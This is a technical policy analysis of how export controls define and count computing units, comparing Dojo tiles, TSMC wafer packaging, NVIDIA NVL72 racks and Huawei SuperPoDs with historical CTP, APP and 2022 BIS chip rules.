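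The move to stacked memory makes sense given the D1's main weakness, its limited on-chip memory. Tesla designed a system of about 120 tiles and about one exaflop, with 1.3 TB of on-chip memory in total. One copy of DeepSeek-R1's weights would fill all of it and leave no room for activations. The weights could sit in the 13 TB on the interface cards, but they would then have to cross the grid every time a layer runs.

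As of December 2026, Tesla has given up the wafer-sized design but kept the Dojo name. In 2025 "Dojo 3" meant a board with many separately packaged chips, but it now means a package with several dies in it. Under a rule that counts packages, the 2025 design would be many small units and the 2026 design a single larger one.

### System-on-wafer packaging as a service

TSMC sells the method behind the tile to any customer under the name system-on-wafer (SoW). Shilov (2024), in *TSMC's System-on-Wafer Platform Goes 3D*, writes that TSMC has offered it since 2020 and that Dojo was the first product to reach mass production with it. A customer can design dies of ordinary size and have TSMC join them, instead of having to design a processor around an entire wafer, as Cerebras did.

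The first version holds only processor dies. TSMC's next version, SoW-X, adds stacked memory by extending CoWoS, the company's usual method for placing processor dies and memory side by side in one package. Wccftech reported in 2025 that such a system could hold up to 60 memory stacks.

TSMC measures these packages in reticles. One reticle is 858 mm², the area a lithography machine can print at once. The dates below come from TSMC's technology symposium announcements (TSMC, 2026), and the areas are converted from reticles.

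| Package | Size (reticles) | Approximate area (mm²) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 5.5 | 4,700 | under way |
| CoWoS | 14 | 12,000 | 2028 |
| CoWoS | more than 14 | more than 12,000 | 2029 |
| SoW-X | 40 | 34,000 | 2029 |

A year earlier, TSMC (2025) had promised SoW-X for 2027, with 40 times the computing power of its current CoWoS packages. The new date looks like a two-year delay, unless a smaller SoW-X arrives first. Wafer-level packaging could fit 58 very large dies in one package (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*). If each die matched the one in an H100, the package's TPP would be about 918,000, more than six times that of a Dojo tile.

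In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC mulls massive 1000W-class multi-chiplet processors* named Cerebras and Tesla as the only companies with wafer-sized processors. Tesla has since dropped the approach, but TSMC expects more customers for it.

A survey by Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory presents joining dies as a way to keep adding computing power with existing manufacturing processes. That would be useful to Chinese companies, since export controls limit their access to the newest processes. The Dojo tile is a good example, because its 7-nanometre dies together match the TPP of about nine H100s, which TSMC makes on a more advanced process.

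Regulators writing a special rule for wafer-scale products would struggle to say where the category begins. Hu and colleagues define wafer-scale computing as anything over 10,000 mm². That definition would include the 14-reticle CoWoS package planned for 2028, even though it is a larger version of the packages that AI chips already use.

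## NVIDIA's NVL72: 72 processors on one rack backplane

NVIDIA's NVL72 puts 72 separate GPU packages in one rack, without the unusual silicon of the Cerebras wafer or the Dojo tile. Copper cables down the back of the rack connect the GPUs at speeds that NVIDIA previously offered only inside an eight-GPU server. The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 use Blackwell GPUs, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 uses the newer Rubin GPU. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that NVIDIA reported in November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

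NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* states that the 72 GPUs function as "a single multi-GPU unit of compute". But a rule could instead count the rack's 18 servers, 72 packages or 144 processor dies.

### Inside the rack

*GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) describes the first version, which has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two of NVIDIA's Grace processors to manage them. Each tray also has its own network adapters and storage for its own operating system, so it is a complete server in the usual sense. Nine more trays hold only switch chips, two in each. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip, so data cross a single switch between any two GPUs.

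In an H100 server, the eight GPUs and their switch chips share one circuit board. In the NVL72, they sit in different trays connected by the backplane's cables. Each GPU sends 900 GB/s, or 7,200 gigabits per second, and receives the same amount. One pair of copper wires carries 200 gigabits per second in one direction, so each GPU needs 36 pairs for sending and 36 for receiving. The 72 GPUs need 5,184 pairs, each in its own cable. Their combined bandwidth is 130 TB/s.

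NVIDIA chose copper over optical fibre because of power and cost. Patel and colleagues calculated that fibre would need 648 transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. These would draw about 19 kilowatts per rack and cost a customer about $2.2 million at NVIDIA's usual margin. But 陶 (2026) explains in a Chinese trade report, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, that copper at these speeds becomes unreliable beyond about a metre. The scale-up domain ends at the rack largely because cheap copper cables reach no further.

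The Vera Rubin rack doubles NVLink bandwidth to 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s in total without adding cables. Both ends of a wire pair transmit at the same time, and each end subtracts a copy of its own signal from what it receives, leaving the other end's signal (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). NVIDIA also doubled the number of switch chips to 36. An inspector who counted the cables in the backplane would miss the increase in bandwidth.

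A 72-GPU domain can also span two racks. NVIDIA's NVL36x2 joins two neighbouring racks of 36 Blackwell GPUs each into one domain. Data going from one rack to the other cross two switches, and 162 extra cables run between the racks. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected most early customers to choose this version because few data centres could power and cool a rack that draws 120 kilowatts. A rule that counted racks would treat the NVL36x2 as two units, each with half the computing power.

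BIS's 2023 entry for equipment that joins computers exempts backplanes. On a plain reading, the exemption covers the NVLink cables inside an NVL72, although they join 18 servers, but it probably doesn't cover the 162 cables that do the same job between the racks of an NVL36x2. No public ruling settles the question.

### Nine to one

The table counts both directions throughout, so its scale-out figures are twice the speeds that NVIDIA quotes for its network adapters.

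| System | GPUs joined by NVLink | NVLink per GPU (GB/s) | Scale-out network per GPU (GB/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| GB200 NVL72, first shipments | 72 | 1,800 | 100 | 18 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1,800 | 200 | 9 |
| Rubin server | 8 | 3,600 | 200 | 18 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3,600 | 400 | 9 |

The first GB200 racks used the same network adapters as most H100 servers, which explains their higher ratio. The GB300 doubled the speed of the adapters, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 doubled the number per GPU. The NVLink figure for the Rubin server is calculated from its four switch chips, which together can carry 14.4 TB/s in each direction.

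The drop in bandwidth at the edge of a current NVL72 is thus no steeper than at the edge of an H100 server. What has changed is the amount of computing power inside the edge. According to Chu and colleagues, a Rubin GPU has 224 blocks of arithmetic units, and each block can do 32,768 multiply-accumulate operations per cycle on 4-bit numbers, at 2.38 billion cycles per second:

224 × 32,768 × 2.38 billion ≈ 17,500 trillion multiply-accumulates per second

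Each processor in a Vera Rubin rack has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 140,000, nearly nine times the H100's. TPP here is twice the processor's rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times four bits. The whole rack has a TPP of about 10.1 million, equal to that of 637 H100s or about 80 eight-GPU H100 servers.

These figures depend on the number format. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell, which would give it a TPP of about 64,000, but BIS uses the format that gives the highest TPP. The 50 petaflops NVIDIA advertises at 4 bits, compared with the 35 used here, is a rate for sparse data.

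The next table counts the Vera Rubin NVL72 in three ways.

| Counted unit | Number in the rack | TPP of each | External bandwidth of each, both directions (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU package | 72 | 140,000 | 5.4 |
| Compute tray | 18 | 560,000 | 16 |
| Rack | 1 | 10,080,000 | 28.8 |

The package figure combines NVLink with the 1.8 TB/s link to the CPU, through which the GPU also reaches the scale-out network. The tray and rack figures leave out the slower network for storage and management.

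A single NVL72 tray has half as many GPUs as an H100 server but 20 times the external bandwidth, because its NVLink traffic has to leave the tray. Under a bandwidth limit on servers, the NVL72 would therefore count as 18 very well-connected machines. A limit on racks would be much less restrictive, because the rack has 72 times the computing power of one package but only about five times the external bandwidth.

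Even so, 28.8 TB/s is over a hundred times the average of about 260 GB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated for a group of processors training DeepSeek-R1. Larger models and shorter steps would use more bandwidth, but a cap on the rack's external bandwidth would have to be very low to slow that run.

NVIDIA projected that a model with 1.8 trillion weights would train four times as fast on 32,000 Blackwell GPUs in NVL72 racks as on the same number of H100s. Blackwell has about 2.5 times the TPP of an H100, so the stronger GPU accounts for much of that gain. The rest would have to come from larger NVLink groups and faster memory, and the projection doesn't separate their effects.

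### 72 GPUs or 144

A Blackwell or Rubin package contains two processor dies, each close to the maximum size that a lithography machine can print. The H100 has only one, so with the H100 it made no difference whether "GPU" meant the die or the package.

NVIDIA counted packages when it named the GB200 NVL72. At its GTC conference in March 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang began counting dies instead, and the planned Rubin rack became the NVL144. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA went back to counting packages in late December and confirmed the name Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026. The company's results for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, published in November 2026, also use that name (NVIDIA). The Rubin rack's design had 72 packages and 144 dies under both names.

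The names of larger systems changed as well, and two of them now refer to more than one machine.

| Name | Year | What the number counts | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 packages | One rack |
| GB200 NVL576 | 2024 | 576 packages | 16 racks of 36 |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | 144 dies | One rack |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | 576 dies, four to a package | One rack of a new design, Kyber |
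| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 packages | One rack |
| Kyber NVL144 | 2026 | 144 packages | One rack |
| NVL576 | 2026 | 576 packages | Eight racks |

This could complicate rules that allow fast links only within a fixed number of chips, as Sastry and colleagues describe. Suppose an agreement allowed 100 GPUs per group but didn't define "GPU". The Rubin rack would comply under its 2026 name but not its 2025 name. US control lists partly avoid this problem, since each Rubin package would probably count as one integrated circuit, like a Dojo tile. A limit on total TPP avoids it entirely, since the rack's total is 10.1 million under either name.

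### Huawei: weaker chips, larger groups

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2025 that the company would meet demand for computing by building larger systems with the manufacturing processes available in mainland China. Huawei calls these systems SuperPoDs and defines one as "a single logical machine, made up of multiple physical machines".

The best known is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, also sold as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that it could reach about 300 petaflops at 16 bits, compared with 180 for a GB200 NVL72, and that it had about twice the scale-up bandwidth. Each Huawei chip had less than a third of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, but the system had more than five times as many chips. It drew about 560 kilowatts, four to five times as much as the NVL72, so each operation took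 well over twice the energy.

Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes, another name for SuperPoDs, despite that inefficiency, the company said in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 chips, with the combined TPP of roughly 300,000 H100s.

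The successor, the Atlas 950, puts 64 chips in each cabinet. Electrical links join the chips inside a cabinet and optical links join the cabinets, so the one-metre limit on copper doesn't apply to the whole system. In 2026 Huawei exhibited a version with 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, and the design extends to 8,192 chips (陶). At full size it would fill 128 racks and 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*.

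Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists one member of the Ascend 950 family at one petaflop on 8-bit numbers and two on 4-bit numbers. Either figure gives a TPP of 8,000. The table applies the chip's listed interconnect speed of 2 TB/s to the whole Atlas 950, on the assumption that this speed covers both directions, as NVIDIA's figures do.

| System | Chips | TPP per chip | TPP of the system (millions) | Scale-up bandwidth (TB/s) |
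|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 40,000 | 2.9 | 130 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 12,500 | 4.8 | 270 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 140,000 | 10.1 | 260 |
| Atlas 950, as exhibited | 1,024 | 8,000 | 8.2 | 2,000 |
| Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 8,000 | 66 | 16,400 |

A Rubin GPU has more than 17 times the TPP of an Ascend 950, yet 16 of Huawei's cabinets come within about 20% of a Vera Rubin rack. At 16 bits, a CloudMatrix 384 roughly equals the Vera Rubin rack. These are peak rates, and the real gap is probably wider because splitting a model among 1,024 chips creates more traffic and waiting than splitting it among 72.

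More parts also mean more failures, and Huawei needs far more chips than NVIDIA to reach the same computing power. 陶 blames ordinary scale-out networks for the unreliability of large clusters, citing Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. That count doesn't show that the network was at fault, because a machine with so many parts would fail often however they were connected.

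A limit on computing power per chip works poorly for Huawei's machines. Under the hypothetical TPP ceiling of 10,000 that the Dojo tile exceeded, every Ascend 950 would pass, even inside a system with a TPP of 66 million. A limit on bandwidth per chip would work better. Weak chips need fast links to act as one large processor, and each Ascend 950 has 2 TB/s, more than three times the 600 GB/s that BIS allowed in October 2022. That limit governed exports of chips to China, so it would not have stopped Huawei from selling its own chips there. An international agreement would need a rule for counting them.

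### The Groq 3 LPX rack

NVIDIA also has the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 processors designed to generate tokens quickly. It works alongside Rubin GPUs, which process the user's input first. Each Groq processor has about 500 MB of on-chip memory, so the rack has about 128 GB, less than half the memory of a single Rubin package. The rack's scale-up bandwidth is 640 TB/s, almost two and a half times that of a Vera Rubin NVL72, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026).

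Cerebras's CS-4 rack has almost the same on-chip memory, 132 GB on three wafers. A per-package limit would apply to three very large units in the Cerebras rack and 256 small ones in the other, although the two racks do similar work.

### Beyond one rack

Other companies also build rack-scale systems. Chu and colleagues list competing designs from Amazon and AMD, and note that Google's processors worked at this scale before the GB200. NVIDIA also sells a 40-rack set called the Vera Rubin POD, which has 1,152 Rubin GPUs. The GPUs form 16 separate NVLink domains, because the scale-out network, rather than NVLink, connects the NVL72s to each other.

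NVIDIA's attempts to extend NVLink past 72 GPUs have gone badly so far. It announced a 576-GPU version of the GB200 in 2024, but the optical links would have added over $5.6 million to NVIDIA's costs, and Patel and colleagues expected almost no one to buy it. In March 2026 Huang showed the Kyber NVL144 rack, in which trays plug into both sides of a rigid circuit board instead of a cable backplane. Connecting 144 GPUs with cables would take more than 20,000 of them.

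On 6 July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that problems manufacturing this 78-layer board had delayed Kyber to 2028. According to *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* (龙), a Chinese news report, SemiAnalysis also said that NVIDIA had dropped a stopgap that placed two NVL72 racks back to back, because cloud companies disliked the odd design and the work of maintaining it. It added that NVIDIA had cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four dies per package, and that the eight-rack NVL576, which would use copper inside each rack and optical links between racks, might ship late or only in small numbers. Four days later, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reported that NVIDIA denied that Kyber was late and said its roadmap had not changed.

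Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes, which extend well beyond one rack, were in commercial use by September 2026. That month Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Overseas customers can still rent the computing power. *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026) reported that Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to them on 30 November.

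Huawei has also announced a supernode of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, the first of which it plans to release in early 2027. The system's eight exaflops on 8-bit numbers would give each chip a TPP of about 15,600, almost the same as an H100's. The system places its optical parts close to the chip packages, which Huawei says replaces 40,000 plug-in transceivers and saves more than 550 kilowatts (TechNode). That much power could run two Vera Rubin racks.

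The larger Atlas 960, which Converge Digest says is targeted for late 2027, would join 15,488 of these chips. At the Atlas 950's 64 chips per cabinet, it would fill 242 cabinets, and a rule that counted scale-up domains would count them all as one unit.

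## Export controls on multiprocessor computers before 2022

There is precedent for counting a whole scale-up domain as one unit. US export controls on supercomputers worked roughly that way for years, because a supercomputer had come to mean a large group of processors. Regulators had to decide which processors belonged to the same computer and whether slow links between them should lower its rating, and they answered differently in 1991 and 2006.

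The early rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Computers* (1994), from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), raised the threshold for a "supercomputer" above its previous level of 195 MTOPS. By about 2001, exporters could send computers rated up to 6,500 MTOPS to all but seven countries without a licence, according to *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list.

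### A discount for loose connections

The rating, called composite theoretical performance (CTP), applied to computers from August 1991 to April 2006. The calculation began with each computing element, typically one arithmetic unit. An element's peak rate was multiplied by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the length of the numbers in bits. A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. TPP gives short numbers less weight than CTP did, counting a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one.

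The formula then ranked the elements from fastest to slowest and added them up, with a discount on every element after the first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is the theoretical performance of one element, and C is a coupling factor that depends on how the elements are connected.

| Connection between elements | Position of the element | Coupling factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 2nd onwards | 0.75 |
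| Separate memories, joined by data channels | 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 × k |
| Separate memories, joined by data channels | 33rd to 64th | 0.60 × k |
| Separate memories, joined by data channels | 65th to 256th | 0.45 × k |
| Separate memories, joined by data channels | 257th onwards | 0.30 × k |

To find the bandwidth term, k, an exporter added up the maximum data rates of all the channels connected to an element, or to a group of elements that shared memory, and divided the sum by 20 MB/s. The result could not exceed 1. The formula also omitted k for elements 2 to 12 if they, or their group, were rated above 50 MTOPS.

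Suppose a machine has 16 servers, each with four processors of 1,000 MTOPS that share memory. One server has a CTP of 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250. Each further server then counts as a group, and the position of its first processor determines its coupling factor. The second server starts with processor 5 and the ninth with processor 33, so servers 2 to 8 count at 0.75 and servers 9 to 16 at 0.60. If every server has at least 20 MB/s of bandwidth, the total is:

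3,250 × (1 + 7 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.60) ≈ 35,900 MTOPS

The same 64 processors get very different ratings if the connections change.

| How the 16 servers are joined | CTP (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary local network | 3,250 |
| Purpose-built links, 10 MB/s per server | 22,000 |
| Purpose-built links, 20 MB/s or more per server | 35,900 |
| One memory shared by all 64 processors | 48,250 |

The first row follows from a note in *Category 4*, under which exporters were not to add up elements joined by local or wide area networks, shared input/output connections or software. Another note required them to add up elements joined by specially designed hardware. The machine was well under the 6,500 MTOPS limit with an ordinary network but over it with purpose-built links, even at 10 MB/s.

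Unlike TPP, CTP thus gave a well-connected machine a higher rating than a poorly connected one with the same processors. But the bandwidth term, k, would be 1 for any current AI system, because modern networks far exceed the 20 MB/s standard. Gigabit Ethernet carries 125 MB/s in each direction, over six times the standard, and an H100's share of a cluster's InfiniBand network is 5,000 times the standard.

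CTP would also have rated a Cerebras wafer at only about 30% of its total performance, if each core is treated as one element. Each of the wafer's 900,000 cores has its own memory, so nearly all of them would have counted at 0.30. Units that share memory, as a GPU's do, would have counted at 0.75. The formula did not distinguish wires inside a chip from wires between cabinets, and the wafer's very fast wiring would not have raised its coupling factors.

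### Why BIS dropped the formula

BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives several reasons for abandoning CTP. CTP did not distinguish vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, from machines built from cheap, widely available microprocessors. By then those microprocessors could also do many short-number operations at once for multimedia, and counting these operations overstated a machine's scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two.

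The calculation was also difficult. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says that it sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design, and that even then experts disagreed about the answer.

Proposals to replace CTP dated back to 1999. Some would have accounted for memory or interconnect bandwidth more rigorously, and others would simply have counted processors. BIS wrote that all of them either raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data than CTP did. The H100 server described earlier illustrates the definition problem, because its external bandwidth depends on whether the rule counts processors or servers. The objection about confidential data is weaker today because NVIDIA publishes its link speeds, although Cerebras still gives no separate figure for the wafer's own connections.

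### Adjusted peak performance

The replacement was adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, which adopted it in December 2005. The formula has no coupling factors:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, to account roughly for how much of its peak rate each kind reaches in practice. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the limit in 2006 was 0.75 WT.

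For example, one core of an AMD Opteron chip running at 2.6 billion cycles per second did two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion per second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. About 480 such cores reached the limit if they all belonged to one computer.

APP kept the two CTP notes on what to add up, and the guide explains how BIS interpreted them. Exporters did not have to add up the performance of nodes joined by industry-standard networks, such as Ethernet, InfiniBand or Fibre Channel, so such a cluster had the APP of its fastest node. They had to add up the performance of nodes joined by proprietary high-performance networks, such as SGI's NUMAlink or IBM's High Performance Switch.

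| Machine | Processors | Network between nodes | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opteron cluster | any number, four per node | Ethernet | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 | Cray's own | 6.4 |
| IBM Cluster1600 | 672 | IBM's own | 1.6 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240, 512 per node | InfiniBand and Ethernet | 0.98 |

The Opteron cluster and the Cray use processors with the same speed, so with 4,096 processors each they would have the same peak performance, but the Cray's APP would be over 1,000 times higher. The Altix would have an APP of almost 20 if BIS had counted all its processors, but BIS counted only one node.

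This leniency was deliberate. BIS explained in the 2006 rule that it had set the 0.75 WT limit to take account of Chinese clusters that were built from commodity parts and already on the Top500 list of the fastest computers. It concentrated on proprietary systems because it had some chance of controlling their supply.

Exporters could have avoided the limit by shipping a large computer as separate boards. Entry 4A003.c therefore covered boards specially designed to combine into a system over the limit, even if each board was under it. It excluded boards designed for a product family whose largest configuration stayed within the limit. In effect, the counted unit was the largest system the board was designed for. Similar wording could cover Tesla's D1 dies if a company shipped 25 of them for someone else to join, although the entry applies to "electronic assemblies" and a bare die probably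 isn't one.

The APP notes fit rack-scale AI systems surprisingly well. NVLink is a proprietary network, so on a plain reading all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 form one computer. The two racks of an NVL36x2 also form one computer because NVLink joins them, but separate NVL72s joined by InfiniBand do not. Huawei's 8,192-chip Atlas 950 would probably count as one computer too, since Huawei designed its links to make the chips work as a single machine.

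Reusing this test today would create a loophole, because the test depends partly on whether a network is an industry standard. Under the 2006 guide, each node would count separately even if a company joined 72 GPUs with very fast Ethernet.

The larger problem is that a processor that cannot do 64-bit calculations has an APP of zero, however fast it is at shorter numbers. Tesla's published rates for the D1 stop at 32 bits, and Cerebras rates its wafers at 16 bits. If neither has 64-bit hardware, a Dojo cabinet or a room full of wafers also has an APP of zero. BIS had excluded arithmetic on shorter numbers because counting it exaggerated a computer's value for science, but AI training relies on it.

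BIS also used the guide to settle two questions that come up again with wafers. It told exporters to leave spare processors, and any others hidden from the programmer, out of the APP calculation. Under this approach, neither Cerebras's spare cores nor any advertised cores that users cannot reach would count. BIS also rated a machine by its performance as shipped, even if the manufacturer could speed it up later for a fee, and recalculated the rating after any such upgrade. The guide applies to APP, though, and BIS has not necessarily extended either answer to TPP.

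### Controls on the links themselves

The computer chapter also limited bandwidth directly. In both 2001 and 2006, entry 4A003.g covered equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 1.25 GB/s. The current wording covers equipment for "aggregating the performance" of computers through external connections faster than 2 GB/s per link, counted in one direction. It is narrower because the equipment must now pool computing power, and it defines how to measure the rate. BIS kept the entry when it revised the AI-chip rules in 2023.

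The 2 GB/s limit is very low by current standards. Each wire pair in an NVL72's backplane carries 25 GB/s in one direction, and each of a GPU's 18 NVLink connections carries 50 GB/s. But the entry exempts internal interconnection equipment and gives backplanes and buses as examples. It also exempts passive equipment and network access controllers, which include the adapters that connect a computer to a network.

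An exporter could object that the backplane isn't internal to any one computer, because every compute tray in the rack is a complete server. The APP notes suggest that if NVLink makes the 72 GPUs one computer, the wiring between them is inside that computer. Plain copper cables would probably also qualify as passive equipment. The same argument weakens the case for controlling the 162 cables between the racks of an NVL36x2, because they join processors that would count as one computer under APP, even though they run outside the cabinets.

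The wiring on a Cerebras wafer does not need an exemption because it is part of a chip and is not sold as equipment for joining computers.

The entry is more likely to cover SwarmX, the Cerebras unit that connects several CS-3s for training. SwarmX sits outside the machines, and each of a CS-3's Ethernet ports runs at 12.5 GB/s, six times the limit. On a plain reading, it is equipment for aggregating the performance of computers, though Cerebras might argue that it is ordinary network equipment. If that argument failed, the entry would control a device that exchanges 150 GB/s in each direction with each wafer, but not the backplane that carries 130 TB/s in an NVL72.

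A lower tier of controls, which BIS justified on anti-terrorism grounds, placed bandwidth limits on smaller units. It covered boards for multiprocessor systems if their channels to other processors had a combined bandwidth above 40 MB/s, and external connections between computers above 80 MB/s.

For chips, entry 3A001.a.3.c covered microprocessors with more than one fast port for direct connection to other microprocessors. This was an early bandwidth limit at the edge of the chip, and it would not have counted the links between cores on a wafer. CTP stayed in use for chips after it was dropped for computers. The 2006 rule moved the formula to the electronics chapter and used it in a licence exception that let companies share some microprocessor technology, up to 40,000 MTOPS, with foreign staff.

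### One chip or the whole machine

By 2023 the United States had two ways of rating the same computer. A commenter on the October 2022 rule complained that the control list set a 29 WT limit under 4A003 and a separate chip-based limit under 4A090, with no explanation of which one governed a licence application. The commenter expected the 4A003 limit to rise soon to 70 WT, over 90 times its 2006 level.

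BIS replied that the measures apply to different goods. The AI-chip entries, 3A090 and 4A090, are based on the performance of a single chip, while APP in 4A003 is the aggregate performance of several chips. Because a computer can exceed both limits, BIS added a paragraph, 4A003.z, for machines that also meet the 4A090 criteria.

Another commenter thought it too broad to control an entire computer because of one chip inside it. BIS disagreed, arguing that exporters could otherwise avoid the chip controls by building the chips into larger products.

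That is a sound reason for looking inside the computer, but not for ignoring the number of chips, as 4A090 does. A rack of 1,000 chips would fall outside the entry if each chip fell below the chip-level thresholds. APP would add those chips together if proprietary links joined them, but the total would be zero if they lacked 64-bit arithmetic. US controls might then apply only because of the rack's buyer or use, for instance if it met the October 2022 definition of a supercomputer, which counts computing power within a fixed volume.

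## The October 2022 rule: 600 GB/s measured at the chip

Adjusted peak performance counts only 64-bit arithmetic, so an AI chip that can't do it scores zero. On 7 October 2022 BIS added a control-list entry, 3A090, that rated individual chips and also counted lower-precision arithmetic. From 21 October exporters needed a licence to send a listed chip to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

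Entry 3A090 covered a chip only if its computing score reached 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's client alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) lists only the bandwidth condition. Under that condition alone, the entry would also have covered fast network switch chips, which move a lot of data but do little arithmetic.

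### The wording of the entry

The computing score was the bit length of an operation multiplied by trillions of operations per second. For GPUs, Dojo dies and Cerebras wafers, it equals TPP, which BIS introduced a year later.

BIS wrote separate formulas for less conventional designs. It treated analogue operations as 8-bit. A unit that works like an artificial neuron, updating one output from N inputs, counted as 2N − 1 operations, with stored weights included in N. For a unit with three inputs and three weights, ordinary counting gives five operations (three multiplications and two additions), but the formula gives 2 × 6 − 1 = 11. BIS later agreed with a commenter that the calculation was ambiguous.

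The bandwidth condition was a single long phrase, and each part of it affects the number:

- "Have or are programmable to have": a chip counted at the highest speed it could reach. A manufacturer could not escape the limit by slowing the links with a setting that the buyer could reverse.
- "Aggregate bidirectional transfer rate": exporters added sending and receiving together, so 300 GB/s each way reached the limit.
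- "Over all inputs and outputs": every connection counted. A GPU's total included its NVLink connections and the PCIe link to the rest of the server.
- "To or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories": traffic between a processor and its working memory did not count. Without this exemption, an H200's memory traffic alone would have been eight times the limit.

BIS assumed that a chip's bandwidth was the highest value its manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. That works well for NVIDIA, but Cerebras claims no figure for the wafer itself.

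### What counts as one integrated circuit

The rule's phrase "to or from integrated circuits" means that the 600 GB/s includes links between two integrated circuits but not links inside one. What counts therefore depends on the legal definition of an integrated circuit.

3A090 referred to a list in an older entry, 3A001.a, for examples. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) had added double quotation marks, which signal a defined term, to the types on that list that lacked them. The table paraphrases the bureau's definitions in force in August 2026.

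| Type | Definition in short |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Circuit elements formed in or on a single piece of semiconductor and inseparable from each other |
| Multichip | Two or more monolithic integrated circuits bonded to a common substrate |
| Hybrid | A combination of parts, at least one of them unencapsulated, joined by normal chip-making methods; replaceable as a whole but not normally possible to take apart |
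| Three-dimensional | Dies or device layers joined by vertical connections that pass right through a die, a layer or the base beneath them |

A substrate is a sheet of base material, with or without wiring, that can carry integrated circuits.

A Cerebras wafer fits the monolithic definition because it is one piece of silicon and Cerebras never separates its 84 dies. An ordinary wafer of H100 dies is also one piece of silicon, but its dies are not really inseparable, since the factory will saw them apart. A note in the control list applies the chip thresholds to wafers whose function has been determined, but does not specify whether exporters should add up the dies on a wafer.

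A Dojo tile fits the multichip definition if the wiring layers joining its 25 dies count as a common substrate. If they do not, there is a good case that it fits the hybrid definition, since TSMC joins the dies with chip-making methods and nobody would normally take a finished tile apart. Under either definition, the links between the D1 dies are internal.

The GPUs in an NVL72 also come in multichip packages, so the connection between the two processor dies in a Blackwell package, which NVIDIA puts at 10 TB/s, is internal. But the 72 packages sit on separate boards in removable trays, with no common substrate joining them. 3A090 would therefore have treated the rack as 72 integrated circuits and counted all of each one's NVLink bandwidth, even though NVIDIA calls the rack a single unit of compute.

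### Eight parts against the two thresholds

For the four older GPUs, the table adds PCIe and NVLink bandwidth. It leaves out InfiniBand because the adapters sit outside the package and the GPU reaches them over PCIe, which is already counted.

| Part | Computing score (limit 4,800) | Bandwidth in GB/s (limit 600) | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 + 64 = 664 | Yes |
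| NVIDIA A800 | 4,992 | 400 + 64 = 464 | No |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 900 + 128 = 1,028 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H800 | 15,832 | 400 + 128 = 528 | No |
| Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 | 40,000 | 1,800 over NVLink alone | Yes |
| Tesla D1 die | 362 × 16 = 5,792 | 4 × 4,000 = 16,000 | Yes |
| Dojo tile | 25 × 5,792 = 144,800 | 4 × 9,000 = 36,000 | Yes |
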